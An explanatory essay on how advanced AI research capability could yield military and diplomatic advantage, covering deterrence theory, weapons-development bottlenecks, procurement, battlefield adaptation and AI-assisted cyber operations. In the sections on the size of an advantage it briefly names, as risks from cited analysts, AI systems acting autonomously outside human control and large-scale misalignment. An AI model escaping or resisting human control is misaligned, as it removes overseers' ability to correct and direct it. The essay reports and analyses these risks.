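# How Advanced AI Research Capability Translates into Military and Diplomatic Advantage

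## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

AI research capability is the ability of AI systems to do original scientific and engineering work, from forming a hypothesis to producing a checked result. Defence analysts study it because research has often led to military power, as it did with radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft. If one state had AI that did research better than the best human scientists, and its rivals did not, it might develop weapons faster, break into foreign networks, find rivals' hidden forces and negotiate from a stronger position. Some writers expect such a state to dominate every other state, while others expect a useful but ordinary advantage that would arrive slowly and be easy to lose.

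### From research to influence

AI research capability leads to military or diplomatic advantage through four steps. First, an AI system capable of research has to make a discovery that matters. Engineers then have to turn the discovery into something that works outside the laboratory, at a price someone will pay. Next, an armed force or a foreign ministry has to adopt it, which means buying it, training people to use it and changing how they work. Finally, it has to affect a rival, for example by making the rival lose a war or give way in a crisis. If any step fails, there is no advantage, however good the research was.

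*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, mentions a case in which an invention did lead to military advantage. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation, but because it let ships fix their longitude, it also changed naval warfare, and nations that had been safe from European navies soon no longer were. The paper also gives a hypothetical case in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A decade later, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans would not yet have made its first deployment. To turn those discoveries into an advantage, a country would still have to build the sensors in quantity, spread them through an ocean and combine their readings fast enough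 to act on, and the United States would have to conclude that its submarines were no longer safe.

If each of the four steps after the research had a 70 percent chance of success, to take an illustrative figure, and the steps were independent, all four would succeed about one time in four. But the steps are not independent. An AI system good enough to discover a new sensor may also be good at designing the production line for it, which is one reason people who expect very capable AI also expect the later steps to follow quickly.

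Students of military change tend to see adoption as the weak point. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Mitre (2025), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, drew a similar lesson from history in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied electricity and other technologies used across a whole economy. They argue that these technologies affect military effectiveness broadly but after a delay, largely by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. They also dispute the common prediction that such technologies spread quickly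 to every military and narrow the gaps between them, so the delay does not necessarily help the weaker side.

The last link can also occur without the others. A government that believes its rival is about to get a disarming weapon may act on that belief, even if the weapon is impossible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, therefore treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in its own right.

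### What AI research can do in late 2026

Writers in this debate use two terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across most cognitive tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses several definitions, most of which describe a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think it could arrive as soon as 2027. Part of the disagreement over military advantage arises because the boldest predictions concern superintelligence, while many of the sceptical replies concern AGI. An AI that does better research than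 the best scientists might be neither, because it could excel at mathematics and chemistry and still be a poor judge of people.

Current AI systems are strongest at research whose results a computer can check. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these proofs in a November 2026 post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

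METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running measure of their ability to do software work, called the "time horizon." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of programming, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs AI agents on the same tasks, then fits a curve for each model relating the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

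In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. The pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

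AI performance lags on work that needs judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that forecasters who extrapolate METR's curve badly overestimate what AI can do in messy, real research. That criticism of the extrapolations is fair, but the doubling of OpenAI's success rate in seven months does not suggest that progress has stalled.

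The effect on AI research may already be large. METR spent part of the autumn examining Anthropic from the inside, and Newsroom America reports the main finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

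A weapons programme includes some work whose results a machine can score, such as searching software for flaws or simulating an airframe, and some whose results it cannot, such as choosing which weapon to build or guessing how an enemy will respond to it.

### Deterrence, by denial and by punishment

Whether a new weapon changes a rival's behaviour is a matter for the theory of deterrence. To deter an opponent is to persuade it not to attack, by making an attack look worse than leaving things alone. In a simplified form, the opponent attacks if

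pG − qC > S

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what success would bring, q is the chance that the victim retaliates, C is the damage the retaliation would do, and S is the value of the status quo. All of these are the opponent's own estimates, which may be wrong.

Deterrence by denial lowers p. A state hardens its bases, hides its forces or builds defences so that an attack will probably fail. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens retaliation, which raises q and C. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, adds positive inducements such as transparency or shared technology, which raise S.

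Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening punishment, because no existing defence can stop a large missile attack. If an enemy could destroy all of a state's nuclear forces in one strike, that state could not retaliate, and in a crisis each side would have reason to shoot first. States therefore try to keep a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. They put missiles on mobile launchers, in hardened silos, or on submarines, which are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues point out that three NATO countries and Russia treat these submarines as central to their deterrents.

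A counterforce strike is an attack that aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be fired. Destroying 95 percent of the targets would be a great success in a conventional attack, but in a counterforce strike it may leave the enemy enough warheads to destroy several of the attacker's cities. When two states can each survive a first strike and retaliate, neither can attack without risking its own destruction. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

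Defensive weapons can also upset the balance. A modest number of missile interceptors would be useless against a full attack, but they might stop the few missiles that survived a counterforce strike, so a rival has reason to count them as part of the offence. Similarly, a sensor network that tracks submarines protects its owner from surprise but also locates targets for an attack.

### How large an advantage?

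The strong claim takes its terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom argued that the chance of gaining one depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before any other had started, but if it took years, several projects might make the transition at about the same time.

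Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a military forecast in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a gap of 20 or 30 years in weapons. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage such a gap gives. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to prepare its defenses, but the US-led coalition had guided munitions, early stealth and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

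The comparison is good evidence about the last step in the chain, from weapons in service to military advantage, but weak evidence about the earlier steps. The coalition already had large numbers of its weapons in service, with crews who had trained on them for years. A state two years ahead in AI research would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would also automate labour, so robot factories would multiply and produce weapons on a scale no rival could match. He concedes that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow this down, but thinks a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike capabilities.

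Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In its most contested claim, Situational Awareness says the lead would be decisive even against a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and interceptors would stop any remaining missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, rejects this, arguing that a disarming strike of that complexity could never be tested realistically and that the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery.

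In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. The distinction matters because evidence for the first is easily mistaken for evidence of the second. An AI that finds thousands of software flaws brings subnuclear dominance closer but may do nothing to counter nuclear-armed submarines on patrol. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems likely to achieve a strategic monopoly.

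RAND's list of problems is wider, and less confident that the leader comes out ahead. Mitre, drawing on a paper of February 2025 with Joel Predd, names five:

- wonder weapons, such as a cyber capability so good that a first strike disables any cyber retaliation
- systemic shifts in the building blocks of military competition, for instance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass
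- nonexperts whom AI coaches through the making of dangerous weapons
- artificial entities, meaning AI with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, possibly outside human control
- instability, as states race for the technology and misread one another

Only the first two describe something a leading state could use against a rival. The third and fourth could hurt the leading state as much as any other, and the fifth comes from the race itself, no matter who wins.

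*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of how the gains might come about. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would alter the balance of power between the United States and China. He proposes five mechanisms: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, consolidated influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Only one of these is military, and not all of them would benefit a state. Loss of control would reduce its power, and its politics could fall into disorder even as it became richer and better armed.

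Stokes also warns that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would need to apply it to specific, worthwhile tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and he adds that this could sometimes prove unworkable. Cost is easy to overlook. An AI-designed sensor that can find a submarine has little value if covering the ocean takes ten million of them and the other side can blind them cheaply.

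Much of this disagreement depends on how AI capabilities improve, which Pruet and colleagues reduce to two limiting cases. In one, capabilities improve gradually as a state puts in more resources, and a rival who is behind has time to adapt. In the other, they jump, and a small lead at the right moment could be decisive. Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas. The systems of late 2026 seem closest to this case, since they can prove the Riemann hypothesis but cannot yet design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. Under spiky progress, a state could gain a sudden advantage in code-breaking or hacking years before it gained one in anti-submarine warfare.

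## From discovery to weapons in service

### Why some problems go first

How soon AI speeds up a piece of military research depends largely on how much it costs to check whether an answer is right. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the cost of using mathematicians and AI agents to look for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break many codes. In its example, half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, might come up with one promising idea a year if they were very efficient, so a single long shot costs about a million dollars. A system of AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

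If the thousand attempts cost $300, each one costs 30 cents and would be worth making even if it were three million times less likely to succeed than the human team's idea. These are rough guesses, and they favour the AI somewhat, since all thousand attempts may repeat the same mistake. But the cost gap is so wide that the AI could be much worse at mathematics than the humans and still be better value.

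The gap narrows quickly once checking costs money. On average,

cost per success = (g + v) / h

where g is the cost of generating an idea, v is the cost of checking it, and h is the chance that it works. For factoring, v is close to zero, because a computer only has to multiply the factors together and compare the result with the original number. Flight-testing parts for a nuclear weapon is very different. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, and puts the price of a test vehicle at $1–2 million in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. If every idea needed a $1.5 million test, a human idea would cost $2.5 million to produce and check, and an AI idea would cost $1.5 million. On each attempt, the AI would now have to be at least 60 percent as likely to succeed as the human team.

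Generous and colleagues also consider two other problems easy to check: designing shaped charges, explosives that pierce armour with a jet of metal, and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. Both are harder to check than factoring. A computer can rank thousands of shaped charges by simulation, but engineers still have to fire the best ones at real armour. Researchers can score a program that recognises submarines against labelled recordings, but they have to test a new kind of sensor at sea. Software flaws are more like factoring, because an attack on a copy of the program either works or fails.

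AI's best-known scientific successes of the early 2020s came on problems where researchers could score the answers. Generous and colleagues compare three of them with the earlier pace of progress. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have brought until 2045. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. A computer can calculate that a compound is stable, but a laboratory has to make it to find out whether it would improve a tank's armour.

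Much weapons engineering falls between these extremes, because a simulation can reject bad designs but cannot fully prove that a design works. According to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design*, GE has a generative AI tool that produces preliminary layouts for a hypersonic ramjet, an engine for flight above five times the speed of sound, in seconds instead of weeks or months. Engineers still have to review, build and test these designs. Simulations need testing too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a rocket launch that collected real vibration data from re-entry for work on the W93, the first new US nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Sandia's engineers wanted more confidence in their computer models before they designed the warhead's non-nuclear parts.

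### The steps that stay slow

Most weapons programmes combine work that AI can speed up with work that it can't. Computer engineers meet the same problem when they speed up part of a program, and they use a formula called Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work, measured in time, that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. If it does 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the project goes 5.3 times faster. Making the AI even faster soon adds little, because an AI that did half the work instantly would still only double the speed of the project.

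The history of one hypersonic missile gives a rough idea of p. The US Air Force's AGM-183A is a glider that a rocket accelerates past five times the speed of sound. According to ExecutiveGov's *Lockheed Gets $694M Air Force ARRW Production Contract*, the Pentagon's testing office began overseeing the missile in July 2018, and in February 2020 the missile passed its critical design review, at which officials decide whether a design is ready to build and test. Flight tests continued through fiscal 2024, and the Air Force awarded the production contract on 29 September 2026. Only 19 of the 98 months between July 2018 and the contract came before the design review. If AI had reduced those 19 months to nothing, the missile would have reached production about 1.2 times faster. The true share that AI could speed up is larger, because engineers keep designing after the review, but a design tool would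 not have shortened the roughly two years between the end of the flight tests and the contract.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats p as fixed. AI might reduce the number of tests a programme needs, by getting more information out of each flight or by making simulations good enough to replace some test flights. A rich state can also run tests in parallel. The formula also measures only how quickly a team finishes a given project, but the team might prefer to use the same time to build a better weapon.

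### A century of undersea sensing

The undersea-sensing example from Pruet and colleagues depends heavily on p. A tenfold acceleration from 2030 would bring the field by 2040 to where planners would have expected it around 2130. The submarines it threatens have to last much longer than ten years. The Department of Defense's *SSBN 826 December 2019 SAR* (2019), an official report on the Columbia class, gives the goal of keeping the boats survivable through 2080. In the example, undersea sensing would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035.

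The Navy plans to buy the last ten of its twelve Columbia-class submarines at one a year from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). It bought the first in fiscal 2021 and expects delivery in 2028, according to Axios' *First Columbia-class sub delivery expected in 2028* (2026). Breaking Defense reports that delivery was originally due in 2027, and that Navy leaders at one point feared it would slip to 2029. If the last boat also takes seven years, it will arrive in 2042, by which time sensing would have reached the level once expected for 2150.

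Microsoft's chief executive has set a similar goal for chemistry and materials science, 250 years of progress in 25. But Pruet and colleagues only suppose the tenfold figure. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so keeps researchers attached to those theories. Even without that problem, some of the work on undersea sensing happens at sea. The table applies the bottleneck formula to this example, assuming that AI does some share of the research ten times faster from 2030.

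| Share of the research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Level reached in 2040, by the old calendar | Year in which the science of 2080 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 2083 | 2039 |
| Half | 1.8 times | 2048 | 2057 |

If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work, the Navy still has a serious problem, because scientific advances otherwise expected by 2080 will come before the last boat is delivered. If AI speeds up half of it, the Navy has until the late 2050s to respond, more than 20 years less than it planned for.

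Generous and colleagues compare the underlying danger to two clocks falling out of step, one measuring how fast a state develops its defences and the other how fast science gives its adversaries new options. Planners have long assumed that these speeds are related. Even modest modifications to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Submarines are also hard to change quickly, because about 70 percent of the critical suppliers for building them are the only source of what they make, according to the Congressional Research Service. Generous and colleagues think it safer to prepare many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, than to rely on modifying existing systems. They acknowledge that this could provoke an arms race.

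### Could hardware become ten times cheaper?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that most of the cost of aerospace products is intellectual labour, and supports this with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, production 31 to 51 percent, and administration, which includes finance, legal work and sales, 21 to 22 percent.

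These accounts alone do not support his factor of ten. If AI made all research and administration free, the company with the lower production share would still have 31 percent of its original costs, a reduction by a factor of about three. The other company would still have 51 percent, so its costs would fall only by about half. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. And research wouldn't be entirely free, because part of its budget goes on propellant, test facilities and hardware.

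Pimpale answers that production includes a lot of hidden desk work. Manufacturing, quality and test engineers all count as production, and the price of a purchased component includes its maker's research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, while its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, and makers sell too few trackers to spread those costs. Pimpale expects defence products to have even more room for savings, because they involve more paperwork and contractors pay higher wages to staff with security clearances.

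The price of a star tracker could collapse, but it isn't clear how much of the fall would require AI. Even without AI, a government that ordered ten thousand would pay far less for each, because the research cost would be spread over all of them. An AI can plan qualification tests and write the reports, but real hardware still has to be shaken, heated and irradiated. The price of some components could plausibly fall tenfold. Judging by the companies' own figures, the price of a whole missile or satellite might fall by a factor of two or three, or by more if automation also reaches the factory floor, as Aschenbrenner expects.

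### What AI has sped up so far

The largest savings in recent weapons work come from Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) says it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years. Finishing in five months instead of 24 is closer to five times faster than to the seven NNSA reports.

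According to Williams, engineers gave a commercial AI model the specifications of the vehicle and its payloads, and the model produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, narrowed them down. The engineers and the model then refined the design together, and humans made the final choice. A 3D printer made the 11-foot body in less than six days, as seven pieces nested inside one another. By the bottleneck formula, a fivefold gain means that AI and 3D printing together sped up at least 80 percent of the work, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

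Aires Tide was also easier to develop than a weapon. Sandia National Laboratories built it to demonstrate a concept, with no plan to produce it, and the version it dropped from a balloon in Utah in May was half size. Preparation took longer than the project itself. An industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos getting its AI model to run on a classified supercomputer. Later projects will not have to repeat all of that work.

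The most important effect may be to make tests cheaper. The weapons laboratories depend on crowded flight schedules run by the armed services, and Williams thinks vehicles like Aires Tide could cut the cost of each flight test perhaps tenfold. In the earlier example, where a test cost $1.5 million, AI ideas had to be at least 60 percent as likely to work as human ones. If the test cost $150,000, they would need to be only 13 percent as likely. Cheaper tests would let AI compete on problems where trial and error used to be too expensive.

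*Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports a second case, in which Honeywell Aerospace got a drone to fly by itself after six weeks of training on software from Shield AI, a California defence company. The companies themselves estimated that the old way would have taken 54 weeks. In July the drone took off, followed a route, steered around a no-fly zone and returned. Honeywell then spent three months training a model to detect and track targets, and in October one drone found a target and passed it to another, which delivered a payload. Most of the ninefold saving came from not having to write software for route planning and communication between aircraft, which Shield AI's product already handled. The case is therefore good evidence that militaries can get autonomous aircraft sooner, though weak evidence that AI can do weapons research.

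All of these gains are in design, software or prototyping. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet led to a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They added that a country with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret.

### Procurement, training and doctrine

Once a prototype works, a government has to buy it, which is very slow in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. At that pace, a sensor network based on a discovery made in 2035 would enter service around 2047. In a separate report in June, GAO complained that officials often measure success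 by money spent rather than capability delivered.

The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it began with technologies that were not ready. GAO wants such technologies to be developed separately before programmes start. AI could worsen this problem by speeding up invention and so giving managers more unfinished technology to put into their plans. It could also help if laboratories used it to finish development before a programme began.

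Some delays come from budgets and shipyard labour rather than research. The Navy planned to start buying its next attack submarine in 2035, but budget limits pushed the date to 2040. It is also buying a new class of ocean surveillance ships, which tow long underwater microphone arrays to track submarines. The programme office estimates that the shipyard's workforce will have to grow by more than 50 percent by 2028 to build them, and a better sonar algorithm would not remove the need for the ships or the workers.

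Software does not need a shipyard, but the people who use it still have to trust it. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, estimated that the best American models were roughly three to six months ahead of open Chinese ones. It called that lead effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to trusted use. AI for the battlefield needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who may authorise what, and connections to older systems that were not designed for it. The Cipher Brief also points out that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access only through the cloud, so troops could lose the models as soon as an enemy cut their communications.

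Danzig's image of a diner with a wired jaw applies to doctrine as well as equipment. Doctrine, the set of principles for how a force fights, determines whether officers use a new tool to do something new. Pruet and colleagues compare the present use of AI with the early use of electricity, when factory owners simply replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The larger gains came later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. An army that uses AI only to write its existing reports faster is like the factory owners who had changed only the engine. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that defence leaders already have the information but lack the "visceral" belief, which suggests that exercises with the technology would do more to change doctrine than further briefings.

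Slow adoption is partly a choice. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly now exceed those of moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy. Later the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic sued. A state can be home to the world's best AI companies even though its armed forces cannot use what those companies make. War can change this quickly. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, have put AI into autonomous drones and adapted it during the fighting.

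### Battle against an opponent who adapts

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that a state with new weapons in service and AI to direct them still could not count on winning. Weisiger considers two advantages that AGI might bring to a battle, better and faster decisions, and thinks that people easily overstate both.

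Game theory sets a limit on what better decisions can achieve. In a contest, a sensible opponent avoids being predictable by choosing partly at random, which is called a mixed strategy. Imagine an attacker who has to cross one of two mountain passes and a defender who can guard only one. The attack succeeds if the pass is unguarded and fails if it isn't. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds half the time, however intelligent they are.

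Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as a historical case. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, and won quickly. But if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superhuman planner might have found the same plan or a slightly better one, but it would still have been a gamble. Weisiger adds that an AI commander might have blind spots of its own, which an enemy would look for and exploit.

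Pruet and colleagues give a reason to expect more from superior planning. Some military moves are traps, attractive at first but harmful several steps later, and they cite rearranging supply lines as a classic example. A planner who looks six steps ahead can set traps that an opponent looking five steps ahead will not notice, so a small improvement in planning could produce a sudden jump in results. A defender who randomises to avoid being predicted is still vulnerable if they fail to see that one of their options would be disastrous.

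The mountain-pass example also treats the attacker's weapons and information as fixed, and AI research could change both. An attacker with a sensor that shows which pass the defender has chosen always wins. An attacker with a weapon that can break through a guarded pass can use either one. Weisiger's argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to doubt the advantage of using AI to command forces than the advantage of using it for research.

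Weisiger suggests that AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than humans could follow, or watch a battlefield so closely that nothing on it could hide. He expects opponents to respond as they have in Ukraine, where each innovation has led to counter-measures. As drones became more important, both sides invested in targeted jamming and in netting, which is cheap and needs no research. Any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target, and firepower is now so heavy that few systems survive for long. The army with the better AI would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what the AI could do. Defenders can use AI too, which Weisiger thinks would make well-supplied defences even harder to break.

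The war supports him in that counter-measures do arrive and production matters as much as design. But it offers little evidence about a contest in which one side does research several times faster, because Russia and Ukraine adapt at broadly similar speeds. Suppose one side fields a new type of drone every six months, and the other needs three months to counter it. The innovator then has an advantage about half the time. If AI let the innovator field a new type every month while the counter-measure still took three months, the defender would never catch up. But the innovator would have to deliver each new design to the front in quantity, and a factory that changes its product every month has little time to become good at making any one design. Pruet and colleagues draw a different lesson from the war, which is that combining digital operations with unmanned systems can undermine old assumptions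 about whether large weapons platforms survive.

Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap further when the opposing army is already weak, much as Iraq's army, unprepared for modern war, was outmatched in the 2003 invasion. He expects a smaller gain against an advanced army that has ordinary AI but no AGI, because many of the benefits of speed come well before AGI. Victory on the battlefield also may not produce the political result the winner wanted. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred.

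## Cyber operations and code-breaking

Cyber operations offer the shortest route from research to advantage because the research can directly produce a usable tool. If an AI finds a flaw in a program and writes code that exploits it, an intelligence agency can copy that code for nothing and use it the same day, without having to manufacture anything. Intelligence agencies can also adopt such tools quickly because they already employ people who break into networks. A new code-breaking method can be put to use just as quickly if sufficiently powerful computers exist to run it.

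Spies can use a software flaw to read a rival's files for years, and an armed force can use it to shut down a port or a radar. The software's owner can also fix the flaw, which ends both uses.

Attackers who find a software flaw still have much to do before they can achieve a military effect. The target has to be running the flawed software, and the attackers have to reach it, move from the first machine they enter to the one that matters, and stay unnoticed. To cause damage, they also have to understand the equipment the network controls and strike when their own forces can exploit the disruption, which may last only hours. Espionage needs fewer of these steps, because it succeeds as soon as the attackers have copied the data. It is also easier to rehearse, because an AI can try an attack thousands of times on its own copy of a common program, while few attackers have a copy of a rival's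 air-defence network.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost all the software the company tested, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company judged the model too dangerous for public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that partners in this scheme, called Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. That total is a poor measure of military value, since many flaws are minor or hard for an outsider to reach.

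One of the recipients was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the agency had tried Mythos on Microsoft's software and compared it with its other tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using the model in offensive operations and that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to adapt it.

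A later New York Times article, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, is more cautious and describes the NSA's use of Mythos as experimental. The agency was testing US defences and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It kept its access even though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products, and one recently departed senior official said losing the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". However, none of these reports describes an operation that succeeded because of Mythos.

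### Attacks with cheap models

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that officials have described did not require anything as capable as Mythos. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers used autonomous penetration-testing tools, which probe a network as a hired tester would, and that some of these tools are free to download. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, they combined the tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers took down some services and breached some systems by exploiting old weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, only faster and more persistently than before.

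The NCSC's annual review found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant. Those figures stop at the end of August, so they exclude the autumn rise. The review also found that Russian hackers were retraining open models for their own intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

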